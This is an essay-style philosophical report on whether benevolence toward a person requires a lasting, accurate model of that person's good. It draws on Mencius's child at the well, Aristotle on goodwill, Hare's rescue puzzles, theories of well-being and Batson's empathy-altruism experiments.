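# Does benevolence toward a person require a stable model of that person's good over time?

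## What the question asks

An aunt buys her nephew a chess book for his fourteenth birthday. She chose it carefully because she wanted him to enjoy it, and when he was ten he talked about little besides chess. He has since given up the game, so the book goes on a shelf. The aunt plainly wished him well, but her idea of what would be good for him came from when he was ten.

Benevolence is the wish that another person fare well, and philosophers have argued about it for centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* traces the argument through David Hume, who counted benevolence among the original features of human nature, and Immanuel Kant, who held that everyone has a duty to help others according to their means. Richard Cumberland and Francis Hutcheson went further and, as Christoph Fehige notes in *The Weight of Self-Love in Benevolence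 and Virtue* (2009), held that benevolence is the only moral virtue. A separate literature on well-being covers what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. This report's question concerns both topics, because it is whether anyone can be benevolent toward a person without a lasting understanding of what is good for that person. The aunt's case suggests that they can, but the question covers several claims, and her case does little to challenge some of them.

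### Benevolence, beneficence and concern

Benevolence is wanting another's good for that person's own sake. Beneficence is doing good to another, whatever the motive. The aunt was benevolent but did her nephew no good. A dentist who thinks only of his fee is beneficent to his patients without being benevolent. Other writers define the terms differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry applies "beneficence" to actions and rules that aim to benefit others, and "benevolence" to the character trait of being disposed to act that way. Cullity, in *Beneficence*, a 2007 chapter on health care ethics, defines beneficence as appropriately furthering the welfare of others, with that as the motive, so the dentist would not be beneficent. Leaving motive out of the definition suits this question better because we can then ask separately what a benefactor wanted, knew and achieved.

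Benevolence is genuine when the other person's good is an ultimate aim, and merely instrumental when someone promotes that good to serve a further aim of her own. Barrett's *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* gives the example of a parent who may want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own.

### What a model of someone's good could be

Nobody can act for another's good without some assumption about what that good is. A model of a person's good is a representation, explicit or not, of what is good for her that can guide action. It can be very simple. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism*, a driver slows down where children are playing because she cares about not hurting them. All she needs to believe about them is that a car would injure them. The belief that drowning is bad for a woman in the water is a similarly simple model. An old friend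 may have a much more detailed one, which includes which of the woman's projects matter to her, which she keeps up out of habit, and what sort of setback would really hurt her.

Models also differ in whether they cover the parts of well-being or only the means to it. The same entry illustrates the difference with a breakfast in which cereal and coffee are the parts, and spoons and mugs are the means. Money and health are means, at least on Cullity's account, because they are worth having for what people do with them. So a benefactor can know a great deal about the means to someone's good without a settled view of what it consists in. Most doctors are probably in that position with most patients.

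A model of a person's good also differs from a list of that person's preferences. Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, describes a depressed man who agrees that an evening with friends would be better for him but asks why that should matter. A benefactor who recorded every choice he made would know his preferences, but following them would lead her to leave him alone. People also give up much of their own welfare for causes and for other people, which would be impossible if whatever they valued were automatically good for them.

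### What may be stable

"Stable" means persisting over time, and it can describe the good, the model or the concern.

A person's good is stable if what makes her life go well stays much the same over time. Some parts of it hardly change, such as the need for air or for relief from severe pain, but others, such as a taste for chess, can vanish in a year. A few philosophers think that even the right theory of well-being may vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* mentions the view that children and adults need different accounts of well-being. If that view is right, growing up changes what kind of thing a person's good is.

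A model of a person's good can be stable in two ways. Its contents may stay fixed, or it may stay accurate because the benefactor keeps revising it. The two coincide as long as the person's good stays the same, but when it changes, a fixed model becomes inaccurate, as the aunt's did. So the claim that benevolence requires a stable model makes sense only if "stable" means that the model stays accurate.

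Concern can also last or lapse. In *The importance of what we care about*, Frankfurt (1982) treated caring as more than desire, and much of the difference lies in how the two behave over time. A desire has "no inherent persistence", a phrase Rousse takes up in *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*. Someone who cares is also committed to the desire's continuing, according to Frankfurt's later book, discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Reasons of Love*. If benevolence is caring in Frankfurt's sense, it includes some persistence of concern but doesn't require a stable model of the person's good. The aunt could be committed for life to her nephew's thriving and have hardly any idea what it involves.

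Fehige does without persistence altogether. He sets out to read a person's virtue, understood as benevolence, off her preferences at a single time. Take a situation *S*, which is a finite set of at least two possible worlds, each with finitely many inhabitants, and let *F* be the worlds in *S* that Mary favours at time *t*. In the first, provisional version of his measure, which leaves out Mary's own happiness, her score for that situation is

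*v*(Mary, *t*, *S*) = (1/|*F*|) × Σ *H*(*w*), summed over the worlds *w* in *F*,

where *H*(*w*) is the total happiness in *w* of everyone except Mary. If she favours two worlds in which other people's happiness comes to 10 and 20, she scores 15. Her preferences at other times play no part. What the formula adds up, though, is the happiness those worlds really contain, whatever Mary may take happiness to be. A well-wisher with a badly wrong idea of what makes people happy would tend to score low. A high score therefore calls for some grasp of other people's good, but the grasp can be gone the next day.

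### Four readings of the thesis

The claim that benevolence requires a stable model can mean at least four things, and different evidence bears on each.

According to the constitutive reading, an attitude without a stable model behind it is not benevolence. Darwall considers a comparison between care and belief that comes closest to an argument for this reading. We hesitate to call a state of mind a belief if it is utterly insensitive to evidence of truth, and one might likewise think that an attitude utterly insensitive to how another person fares is hardly care. But someone who knows very little about what is good for a person is not necessarily insensitive to it, because they can still be ready to respond to whatever it turns out to be. Darwall also explains welfare in terms of care. He holds that what is good for someone is what it would be rational to want for her insofar as one cares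 about her, and he regards care as a natural psychological state that we can identify without first defining welfare.

One clear case of benevolence without a lasting model of the person's good would refute the constitutive reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism allows that a person who is wrong about what benefits another can still act from an altruistic motive, so the model need not be correct. But this is not quite a counterexample, because the mistaken helper still has a model and may have held it for years.

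On the success reading, benevolence will not reliably benefit a person unless the benefactor has a stable model of that person's good. Cullity observes that some ways of furthering other people's welfare are naive, foolish or even pernicious. A benefactor who reliably does good with little lasting knowledge of the people she helps would count against this reading. She might give them money and let them choose how to spend it, since people usually know their own hunger and tastes better than a stranger does. One lucky gift would not be enough, because the claim is about reliability.

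On the virtue reading, a benevolent wish does not require a stable model of the person's good, but benevolence as a complete virtue does. The entry on altruism comes close to this view when it concludes that altruism is "fully admirable only when combined with a correct understanding of well-being". But a defender of the virtue reading still has to explain why an understanding that is correct at the time, but does not last, falls short. A likely explanation is that people show virtues over years of dealing with others. A possible counterexample is an emergency nurse who sees each patient once, treats all of them with skill and kindness, and remembers none of them by the end of the month. If her benevolence lacks nothing, the virtue reading is false, or true only of closer relationships.

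The evidence reading concerns how we tell whether concern is genuine. Someone who takes trouble to find out what is good for a person, and corrects her view when it proves wrong, thereby gives us evidence that she cares. In terms of probability, the effort is evidence of genuine concern if

P(effort | genuine concern) > P(effort | no genuine concern).

Darwall gives a reason to expect that a benevolent person will probably make the effort, since on his account caring for someone involves dispositions to attend to her as well as a wish that she benefit. The evidence reading is most open to doubt when it comes to people who aren't benevolent. If people who act for gain take just as much trouble, the effort is not evidence of benevolence. And a person who makes no effort may lack the time or the means. The evidence reading could be true even if benevolence didn't require a model of the person's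 good.

### Three theories of what is good for a person

How much a benefactor must know, and for how long, depends on what well-being is. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, all of which can address how a person fares at one time or how her life goes as a whole.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured an experience by its duration and intensity. John Stuart Mill added quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could outrank any amount of animal pleasure. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person whatever experiences she most wanted while she was plugged into it. Many people think such a life would lack something, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being warns against dismissing hedonism on that ground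 alone. A benefactor who accepts hedonism has to know what a person feels and what would make her feel better. On Bentham's version, the benefactor can consider each experience separately. An hour's relief from pain is a gain whatever the rest of the person's life is like, provided it does not bring worse pain later, so the benefactor has to look ahead only as far as the effects reach.

Desire theorists hold that a person does well to the extent that she gets what she wants, and much of their debate is about which wants count. If only present desires do, an enraged boy who for a moment wants to shoot himself to spite his mother would be better off doing it. Counting satisfied desires over a whole life avoids that result, but it implies that addiction would benefit someone in Derek Parfit's example of a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure, only a strong craving each morning that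 the next dose satisfies. Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole avoids this implication, but still counts monastic life as best for an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to remain a monk because he has no conception of anything else. The informed version therefore holds that the best life is the one a person would want if she knew all the non-evaluative facts. Each revision gives a benefactor more to find out, from what someone wants this afternoon to what that person would want for her entire life, given knowledge she may never have. The benefactor must also set aside desires that have nothing to do with the person's own welfare, a difficulty that Barrett calls the scope problem.

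Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for people even if they do not enjoy or want them. Cullity finds four kinds of good on most such lists: fellowship, enjoyment, achievement in worthwhile projects, and knowledge worth having. Critics find the approach élitist, and some of its defenders reply with a hybrid view, on which a listed good benefits people only if they also enjoy or want it. A benefactor can easily form a lasting general model from the list, because friendship will presumably be as good for the nephew at forty as it is at fourteen. But she has to know him to learn which friendships and projects are good for him, and she has to keep learning as long as these change. On the hybrid view, she must also keep track of what he enjoys or wants.

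### How the cases divide the question

In ordinary life, concern for a person, knowledge of them and a settled good usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them benevolence depends on. The nine cases below each remove or alter one of them. A rescuer who pulls a stranger out of the water has concern but almost no knowledge. A well-informed benefactor who acts for gain has knowledge without concern, and a friend whose help goes wrong has concern but false beliefs. In three other cases, the person's good is unsettled: a child's good is still forming, dementia has changed what a patient wants, and a person facing a life-changing choice may come out of it caring about different things. The last three cases are a robot that learns what a person wants, a chatbot trained on its users' approval, and an AI companion that remembers its user. These artificial agents may store a great deal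 about a person for a long time, but whether they have any concern for that person is an open question.

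## A stranger in danger: concern with little knowledge

### The child at the well

Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, asked people to suppose that someone suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well. He claimed that anyone in that position would feel alarm and compassion. The example appears in the *Mencius* (2A6), a collection of his sayings and debates. The onlooker may never have met the child and may know nothing about the child's character or family, and she has perhaps a second to take in what is happening.

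Mencius wanted to show that everyone has what Charles Muller, in his translation of *The Book of Mencius*, calls "a heart which cannot stand to see the suffering of others". The example supports this only if the feeling is concern for the child, so Mencius rules out three other explanations. In the translation that appears in 1000-Word Philosophy's *Mengzi's Moral Psychology, Part 1* (2018), the onlooker is not trying to win favour with the child's parents, does not want fame among neighbours and friends, and is not reacting to the unpleasant sound of the child's cries. Any of these motives would make the concern instrumental. This is less obvious for the crying, but someone who only wanted the noise to stop would be just as content to walk out of earshot.

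Much of the argument depends on the word "suddenly". The onlooker feels alarm before she has had time to work out that a rescue would please the parents. This is fairly good evidence that her alarm doesn't come from calculating motives. It is weaker evidence that she isn't reacting to the sound of the crying, since people recoil from an unpleasant noise as quickly as they feel pity.

The suddenness also means that the evidence reading can be true only of situations that leave time to learn about the person. At the well, promptness is better evidence of genuine concern than any effort to learn about the child. If an onlooker paused to ask what sort of child this was, we would doubt that she cared.

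In the example, Mencius says that anyone would have the feeling, not that anyone would run to the well. He calls compassion one of four sprouts in human nature that people must "fill out", and does not think that the feeling is already benevolence. At the end of the chapter, he compares filling out the sprouts to a fire starting up or a spring breaking through (Bryan Van Norden's translation, reproduced with slight changes in the notes to *episode 9 of This Is the Way*, on moral sprouts). He says that people who fill out their sprouts can care for everyone "within the Four Seas", while those who do not cannot even serve their own parents.

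Readers disagree about what filling out involves. The blog post *Ability and cultivation in Mencius 2A/6* sets out one reading, in which a person gradually cultivates her compassion into full benevolence. But Mencius also says that anyone who has the sprouts and claims to be incapable of virtue is stealing from himself, which suggests that people are already able to be good and don't use the ability. The onlooker isn't short of information about the child on either reading. The chapter therefore supports the virtue reading's claim that a benevolent impulse falls short of the complete virtue, but not its claim that a stable model would make up the difference. Serving one's parents well presumably takes some lasting knowledge of them, but Mencius doesn't mention it here.

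### Goodwill toward a competitor

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes an even slighter response to strangers. Goodwill, he writes in the fifth chapter of Book IX, can arise suddenly, toward people we don't know and without their knowing it. Spectators at a contest, for example, take to a competitor and want him to win, but they would not join him in anything or go to any trouble for him. Aristotle compares goodwill to the pleasure of looking at someone, which is how love begins but is not yet love. If goodwill lasts long enough for people to become close, it can turn into friendship.

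This goodwill seems to qualify as benevolence. Aristotle denies that someone who wishes another well in the hope of gain has goodwill toward him. It is less clear whether goodwill amounts to concern. Most commentators take wishing someone well for his own sake to be disinterested concern, but Kim, in *Is Aristotelian Friendship Disinterested?*, argues that it hardly counts as concern, because it gives the well-wisher no reason to do anything on the other's behalf. Kim thinks it is closer to an absence of ill will.

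Kim also points out that goodwill is a response to qualities in the other person, chiefly apparent virtue. The spectators warm to the competitor because he looks brave. Someone who sees a toddler at the edge of a well responds to the danger, whatever the child is like. So Aristotle's account does not really cover Mencius's case, even though both responses are sudden and can be felt toward a stranger.

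The spectators also know very little. They can see that the competitor wants to win, but they don't know whether winning would be good for him or what he has sacrificed to train. This doesn't matter while they only watch, because their ignorance can't harm him unless they act. But anyone who means to help needs to know at least enough to tell helping from getting in the way.

### What a toddler has to understand

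The psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello looked for the beginnings of that ability in children of 18 months, who could barely talk, if at all. For *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees* (2006), they tested how the children responded to an adult who was having trouble with a task. In one situation, shown in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Study videos*, the adult accidentally dropped a marker on the floor and could not get it back. The children helped readily in a variety of situations. They did so spontaneously and for complete strangers, according to *Baby's helping hands* (2006), the Max Planck Society's press release on the study.

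Warneken and Tomasello put three young chimpanzees in the same situations. Warneken (2009) later summarised the results: the chimpanzees helped reliably when an object was out of reach, but not when the problem was more complex. Human infants help in such situations from at least 14 months, and learn to help in more kinds of situation over the following months.

The researchers concluded that this kind of helping requires both an understanding of the other's goal and an altruistic motivation. The comparison with chimpanzees gives some reason to treat these as separate. In a statement quoted in The Psychologist, the researchers said that children and chimpanzees are both willing to help but seem to differ in their "ability to interpret the other's need for help". On that view, a chimpanzee that doesn't help with a harder task may be as willing as a child but not understand what the adult is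 trying to do. Three chimpanzees are too few to settle the matter, and they might also help less with harder tasks because their motivation is weaker. But their reliable help with out-of-reach objects suggests that they were willing.

A child who hands back a marker only has to see that the adult wants it and can't reach it. She doesn't need to know anything about him that will still be true in five minutes. She also doesn't need to know whether his goal is good for him, and she would presumably hand back a dropped cigarette just as willingly. A sceptic could say that she only likes to see an action completed, in which case her help is not benevolence. But Warneken and Tomasello noted in a follow-up paper that children as young as 12 months show concern for people in distress and sometimes try to comfort them. If some of the helping at 18 months comes from the same concern, that helping is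 benevolent, even though the child's model of the person lasts only as long as the task.

### Two men and one boat

The onlooker at the well can see whom she is worried about. Caspar Hare, a philosopher at MIT, considers benevolence without even that knowledge. He describes his book *The Limits of Kindness* (2013) as an attempt to derive a substantial ethical theory from very spare assumptions about rationality, benevolence and essence. In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Richard Chappell calls the assumption about benevolence "minimal benevolence". It holds that a decent person treats an improvement in someone's welfare as a reason to prefer the situation that contains it, though other reasons may outweigh it.

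In Hare's opaque rescue, Andy and Ben are waiting for help in different places, and a rescuer has time to reach only one of them. She can reach one man in 3 hours by rowing left, or the other in 2.5 hours by rowing right. As far as she can tell, each man is equally likely to be in either place.

Suppose she did know, and that Andy was on the left. She might then have no preference between reaching Andy in 3 hours and reaching Ben in 2.5. The half hour matters to her, because she would rather reach Andy in 2.5 hours than in 3, but it seems too small to decide between two people's lives. Hare allows that a rational and decent person can have preferences like these. The puzzle is what she should do when she doesn't know who is where.

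| | If Andy is on the left and Ben on the right | If Ben is on the left and Andy on the right |
|---|---|---|
| She rows left | She reaches Andy in 3 hours; Ben dies | She reaches Ben in 3 hours; Andy dies |
| She rows right | She reaches Ben in 2.5 hours; Andy dies | She reaches Andy in 2.5 hours; Ben dies |

According to Prospectism, which Hare favours, she should choose the option with the better prospects. Take Andy. Let *r* be how good it is for him if she reaches him in 2.5 hours, *s* how good it is if she reaches him in 3, and *d* how good or bad it is for him to die. If she rows right, his prospects are worth ½*r* + ½*d*, and if she rows left they are worth ½*s* + ½*d*. The difference is

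½(*r* − *s*),

which is positive as long as half an hour less of waiting is better for him. The same holds for Ben, with his own values for *r*, *s* and *d*. So rowing right gives each of them better prospects.

To choose between left and right, the rescuer only has to believe that each man would be better off if help came sooner. She doesn't have to know how bad death would be for either man or how either would spend the rest of his life.

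This works because the chances are even. Suppose she hears a rumour that makes it 60 per cent likely that Andy is on the right, and let *d* be 0, *s* be 1 and *r* be 1.01 for both men. Rowing right is now worth 0.606 to Andy and rowing left 0.4. For Ben, rowing right is worth 0.404 and rowing left 0.6. With a little information about who is where, she no longer has an option that is better for both.

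Deferentialists compare the outcomes in each column of the table. If the rescuer knew whether Andy was on the left or the right, she would have no preference between the outcomes. She therefore already knows what her better-informed self would think, and may defer to it and have no preference now. This reasoning lets her ignore a half hour that would matter to either man, though it is attractive to anyone who believes that benevolence should depend on the facts about particular people.

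Hare grants that choosing between the two views is "a difficult, open problem", but he thinks the rescuer has some reason to prefer the shorter route and no reason to prefer the longer one. In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare (2016) adds that when we deal with one individual, it is fine to act in that individual's expected interests, and that many such dealings can together make up our dealings with a group. In this case, a rescuer who thought only of Andy would row right, and so would one who thought only of Ben, so it would be strange if thinking of both took away her reason to do so.

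*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) raises a further difficulty for Deferentialism, whose underlying principle conflicts with stochastic dominance. Roughly, this is the rule that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of goodness, and a better chance of reaching some. Rowing right is better by this rule because it gives a 50% chance of reaching Andy in 2.5 hours and a 50% chance of reaching Ben in 2.5 hours, while rowing left gives the same chances of reaching each of them half an hour later. Deferentialists miss this because they never compare an outcome in one column with an outcome in the other.

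Choosing what gives everyone better prospects is not always this easy to defend, though. Tarsney and his co-authors consider two people who may each live as an artist or a banker. Neither life is better than the other, and a slight improvement to one would not make it better than the other. In the first lottery, a coin flip decides which person becomes the artist and which the banker. In the second, heads makes both of them slightly better-off artists and tails makes both of them bankers. The second lottery gives each person better prospects, yet none of its possible outcomes is better than any outcome of the first. Tarsney and his co-authors treat this clash as an argument that lives are always comparable. They add that people who disagree should probably side with the better prospects, which would mean giving up Deferentialism. Either way, their argument supports the rescuer in rowing right.

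### Objections from the person in the boat

Chappell objects to another implication of Prospectism, that the rescuer should choose exactly as she would in a case without any conflict. In that case, the same man is waiting whichever way she rows, and another man, out of her range, will die whatever she does. Chappell thinks the two situations are surely not morally equivalent, since her choice settles who dies in only one of them. He would expect this difference to affect what she ought to do in at least some such pairs of cases, and he complains that Hare never considers this. Hare (2009) had already recognised the contrast in *Perfectly Balanced Interests*, where he counts it a major challenge in moral theory to explain striking differences between decisions that involve conflicts of interest and decisions that do not. Still, the objection has little force in the case of Andy and Ben, because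 rowing right seems sensible with or without the conflict.

It is more damaging in a grimmer case that Harman (2015) discusses in her review of the book. Amy, Brian and Celia were trapped on islands. The rescuer has picked up one of them, but she can't tell which because the person is taped into a gorilla suit. She can reach the other two only by killing her passenger, quickly and painlessly, and burning the body as fuel. If she does, each of the three has a one-third chance of a painless death and a two-thirds chance of a long life. If she doesn't, each has a two-thirds chance of a long and painful death. Hare concludes that someone who really cares about all three will kill the passenger.

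Harman suggests how an opponent might resist. If we call the person in the suit Sam, the opponent can ask whether the rescuer can justify to Sam what she is about to do. Killing Sam does not give Sam a two-thirds chance of survival. Amy, Brian and Celia have that chance only as long as the rescuer thinks of them by those names, and the person in front of her does not have it.

The same device works on the boat. Call whoever is on the left Lee. Rowing right gives Lee no chance, so it is not better for everyone under every description. That doesn't make it the wrong choice, because whoever is on the right would have the same complaint about rowing left. But it does show how little knowledge the rescuer's concern for each man involves. She wants both Andy and Ben to live, but she can't tell which of them she will leave behind.

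More knowledge would not necessarily give the rescuer more guidance. Hare also argues that she should kill her passenger when she knows that it is Amy, but Harman explains that this argument fails if she knows enough about Amy. The lives of people she knows in detail may be on a par, with neither better than the other and yet not equally good, and then Hare's reasoning for killing Amy doesn't apply. Harman stresses that knowledge alone has this effect, without any loving relationship. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to doubt Hare's theory, while those who accept it have to allow that a benefactor who learns more about people may be less certain what benevolence requires of her.

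### Does every rescuer have a model?

A defender of the constitutive reading can reply that all of these people have a model. The onlooker believes that a fall would kill or injure the child. The rescuer in the boat believes that death is bad for anyone and that it is better not to wait. The reply is correct, because an onlooker with no idea that wells are dangerous could not feel alarmed for the child. But the constitutive reading requires a *stable* model of *that person's* good, and it is doubtful that a belief about what is bad for anyone meets both conditions.

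The belief is certainly stable. The rescuer has probably held it since childhood, and it stays accurate without revision because people are so alike in this respect. There are exceptions, perhaps including someone in great pain who has swum out to die, but they are rare enough that a rescuer can act on the belief.

It is much less clear that her benevolence depends on the belief lasting. A rescuer with severe amnesia might gather from a child's screams that the water is dangerous, and forget it within the hour. As she wades in, she wants the child to live for the child's own sake, and forgetting later does not change what she wants now. Understanding the danger may require many lasting beliefs about bodies, water and pain, as a defender might answer, but a man who had pushed the child in would rely on the same lasting knowledge that drowning is bad for children. Stability of this kind may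 be necessary for any thought about harm, and it has no special connection with benevolence.

Whether the belief is about this person depends on the case. The onlooker can apply it to the child she sees, which makes it a belief about that child's good, however little else she knows. The rescuer in the boat can apply it to Andy and Ben by name. If she didn't know their names, she could apply it only to whoever was on the left and whoever was on the right. Donors to large charities are often in that position, and Hare asks in another paper whether people who don't give can console themselves that no particular person is worse off for it.

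Chappell gives the example of a mother who loves her deaf son Dale and would not prefer to have had a happier son, Hamish, in his place. Her concern is for Dale in particular, whereas the rescuer would row just as hard if another man had taken Andy's place overnight. Still, when the rescuer reaches Andy, she wants him to live for his sake and not for some further purpose, just as she would have wanted the other man to live for his.

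The defender therefore has to decide how much a model must contain. If a belief that is true of everyone is enough, these cases don't refute the constitutive reading, but almost anyone able to help or harm another person will meet the requirement. If a model must include something lasting about what is good for this person in particular, the onlooker at the well has none, and the defender has to say that she isn't benevolent. Mencius might partly agree, since he thought her compassion was only a sprout. But he ruled out the parents, the neighbours and the noise as her motives because he took her to be concerned about the child, and it is hard to deny that she is.

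The rescue cases narrow the scope of the success reading. A rescuer can reliably do strangers a great deal of good without lasting knowledge of any of them, because the emergency determines which part of their good is at stake. This holds only while the emergency lasts. Once the child is safely away from the well, she can't work out from the belief that death is bad for anyone whether to comfort him, scold him or take him home. If he was running away from home, she will need to find that out.

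## A well-informed benefactor who acts for gain

### The shopkeeper and the adviser

In the *Groundwork*, Kant contrasts two honest shopkeepers. One, in Velleman's retelling, gives correct change because he wants to attract more customers. The other would rather shortchange people and refrains only because he has a duty not to. Kant thought only the second man's honesty had moral worth. But the two differ little in benevolence, since one wants trade, the other wants to do his duty, and neither has the customer's good as an ultimate aim.

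A shopkeeper can be honest while knowing almost nothing about his customers. To see what knowledge would add, suppose that Clara hires an adviser at 25 and keeps him for forty years. Each year she pays him a fee that rises with how well her life is going. Suppose also, unrealistically, that they can measure this accurately. The adviser, who wants only the money, finds out what work suits her, which friends do her good and how long she takes to get over a setback, and he revises his view as she changes.

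The benefactor's model of Clara's good stays accurate for decades, so it is stable in the relevant sense. He also benefits her, but he isn't benevolent, because any goodwill he has is, in Aristotle's words, "rather towards himself". So even a stable, detailed model isn't sufficient for benevolence.

None of the four readings claims that a stable model of a person's good is sufficient for benevolence, so the adviser refutes none of them. But his case does limit the evidence reading. He takes as much trouble over Clara as a devoted friend would, so she can infer almost nothing about his motives from his diligence. She would have better evidence if he took the same trouble with nothing to gain.

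### If helping stopped paying

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains instrumental desires using a familiar account of practical reasoning, in which a desire and a belief together produce another desire. Someone who wants an espresso and believes the bar on Main Street is the best place to get one comes to want to go to Main Street. Some desires must be ultimate, because otherwise the chain of desires would run in a circle or never end.

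The adviser really does want Clara to flourish, and he may lie awake when she is ill. But he wants this only because he wants the fee and believes that her flourishing will increase it. If he lost that belief, we would expect him to stop wanting her to flourish. This suggests testing a benefactor's motives by asking what he would do if he no longer gained from helping.

A little algebra shows why the test has to be counterfactual. Let *G* be how well Clara's life goes and *F* the adviser's fee, and suppose that he ranks outcomes by

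*aG* + *bF*,

where *a* is the weight he gives to her good for its own sake and *b* the weight he gives to money. Under the contract *F* = *kG*, so he ranks outcomes by (*a* + *bk*)*G*. A man who cares only about money (*a* = 0) and a man who cares only about Clara (*b* = 0) will then give her the same advice. If the adviser cancels a holiday to help her, she learns that the sum *a* + *bk* is large, but not how it divides. Once the contract ends, *k* is 0 and only *aG* remains. If a rival offers to pay him for ruining her, *k* is negative, and he will turn the money down only if *a* is greater than *b*|*k*|.

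The test is hard to apply. When the fee stops, the adviser may still hope for a legacy or a good reference, so we learn little from his behaviour until he has nothing left to gain. Even then, he may keep helping out of habit. Gęsiarz and Crockett, whose work the Stanford entry describes, argue that people sometimes repeat helpful behaviour because it was rewarded in the past, even when it no longer is. Conversely, an adviser who stops helping when the fee stops may care a good deal about Clara but have to earn a living elsewhere.

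A few desires are also hard to classify even when we know all the facts. Stich and his co-authors give the example of wanting to be the one who relieves a friend's suffering. It might help to ask whether such a person would be pleased or disappointed to hear that someone else had relieved it first, though many people would probably be a bit of both.

### Is every benefactor like the adviser?

Psychological egoists hold that all ultimate desires are self-interested. Thomas Hobbes wrote that no man gives except "with intention of good to himself". La Rochefoucauld called the most disinterested love "but a kind of bargain", a line the psychologist Daniel Batson quotes in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009). If egoists were right, the onlooker at the well would be acting for her own benefit, and nobody would be benevolent, whether or not they had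 a model of anyone's good.

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, gave the classic reply in his *Five Sermons* (1726). He distinguished self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from particular appetites and affections, which aim at external things. He argued that self-love could achieve nothing without the particular affections, because happiness comes from getting things we already want. Food, for example, pleases us because we have an appetite for it. So if helping Clara gave someone pleasure, the helper must already have wanted her to do well, and the pleasure can't explain that desire.

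In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson found a gap in Butler's argument. Even if nobody enjoys getting a thing without first wanting it, the want may not be ultimate, since a person may want the thing because she expects to enjoy it. Butler's example of revenge is stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites it as one of the earliest examples of a desire that is neither self-interested nor benevolent. A vengeful man may want his enemy harmed even if he suffers greatly himself as a result. If that desire is ultimate, egoism is false, but this doesn't show that anyone is benevolent.

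Butler also remarks that self-love aims at our own happiness whether or not we have a distinct idea of it. If people can pursue their own good with only a vague idea of it, it seems odd to insist that they need a clear and lasting idea of someone else's good in order to want it. The parallel isn't perfect, because people usually feel it when they have misjudged their own happiness, whereas a benefactor may have to wait for someone to tell her that she has misjudged another person's. But that difference affects how well she serves him and has little to do with whether she wishes him well.

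Sober and Wilson doubted that behaviour alone could show whether a helper is benevolent or acts for gain. Whatever she does, a defender of egoism can suppose that she did it for a reward nobody else could see, such as relief from her own distress or freedom from guilt. Her case is then like the adviser's contract, with a private reward in place of the fee. As long as the reward always comes with helping, we cannot tell from her help which motive she had.

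### Elaine and the electric shocks

Batson spent decades looking for situations in which people could get the private payoff without helping. According to his empathy-altruism hypothesis, empathy produces an ultimate desire for the other person's welfare. By empathy he means feelings for someone in need, such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness. He distinguishes it from personal distress, such as feeling upset, anxious or alarmed. Mencius's onlooker has both, since she feels alarm and compassion.

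In an experiment Batson and his colleagues published in 1981, students watched what they took to be live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. Elaine was an accomplice of the researchers and the video was a recording. After two trials, she said a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the student watching whether she would take Elaine's place.

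The researchers told some students that they could leave if they declined, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials. They also gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, showing values and interests either very similar to the student's own or very different. Earlier work by Dennis Krebs had suggested that people respond more strongly to the pain of someone who resembles them, so Batson expected students to feel more empathy for Elaine when she seemed similar to them.

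If students help only to end their own discomfort, those who are free to leave should help less, however much empathy they feel, because leaving is an easier way to end that discomfort. If empathy instead makes them want Elaine's suffering to stop, leaving won't satisfy them, so students with high empathy should help whether or not they can leave. The proportions who agreed to take Elaine's place were as follows.

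| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Free to leave | 18% | 91% |
| Must keep watching | 64% | 82% |

Students with low empathy helped much less when they could walk away, but those with high empathy helped no less. Further experiments that varied empathy and escape in other ways mostly produced the same pattern. The exception was a study in which the researchers described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", and even students who felt a good deal of empathy helped less when they could leave. Batson could accept this result, because a desire for Elaine's good may be ultimate and still be weaker than a desire to avoid severe pain.

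The students who took the shocks knew Elaine from one questionnaire and a few minutes of video. If they acted for her sake, they were nearly the adviser's opposite, because they cared about her but had almost no model of her good beyond the belief that shocks hurt her.

An egoist has a good answer to the 1981 result, though. Leaving the room only ends the discomfort if the student stops thinking about Elaine, and people who feel strong empathy may expect to keep thinking about her. Few of us would expect to feel better after walking away from our own mother in distress. Stocks, Lishner and Decker tested this in 2009 by varying how easy people believed it would be to stop thinking about the victim. Even when people believed it would be easy, those who felt more empathy were more likely to help.

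A benefactor might also gain by avoiding other people's disapproval. In a 1986 study by Jim Fultz, Batson and others, students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and then had a chance to spend time with her. Some believed that nobody, including Janet, would find out if they declined. Others believed that both Janet and the experimenter would know. In both groups, students told to imagine how Janet felt offered her more time than those told to be objective.

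### Oneness

Other studies by Batson and his colleagues tested guilt, shame, sadness and the wish to share in the victim's relief as egoistic motives for helping. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues objected to testing these motives separately. They argued that ruling out guilt in one situation and sadness in another doesn't rule out egoism in either, because sadness may be at work where the researchers tested for guilt.

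They also proposed a rival explanation, oneness, that Batson had not tested. When people take someone's perspective, or recognise a relative or friend, they may come to see more of themselves in that person, in which case their help is partly for themselves. The objection applies directly to the 1981 experiment, where the researchers aroused empathy by making Elaine resemble the student who was watching.

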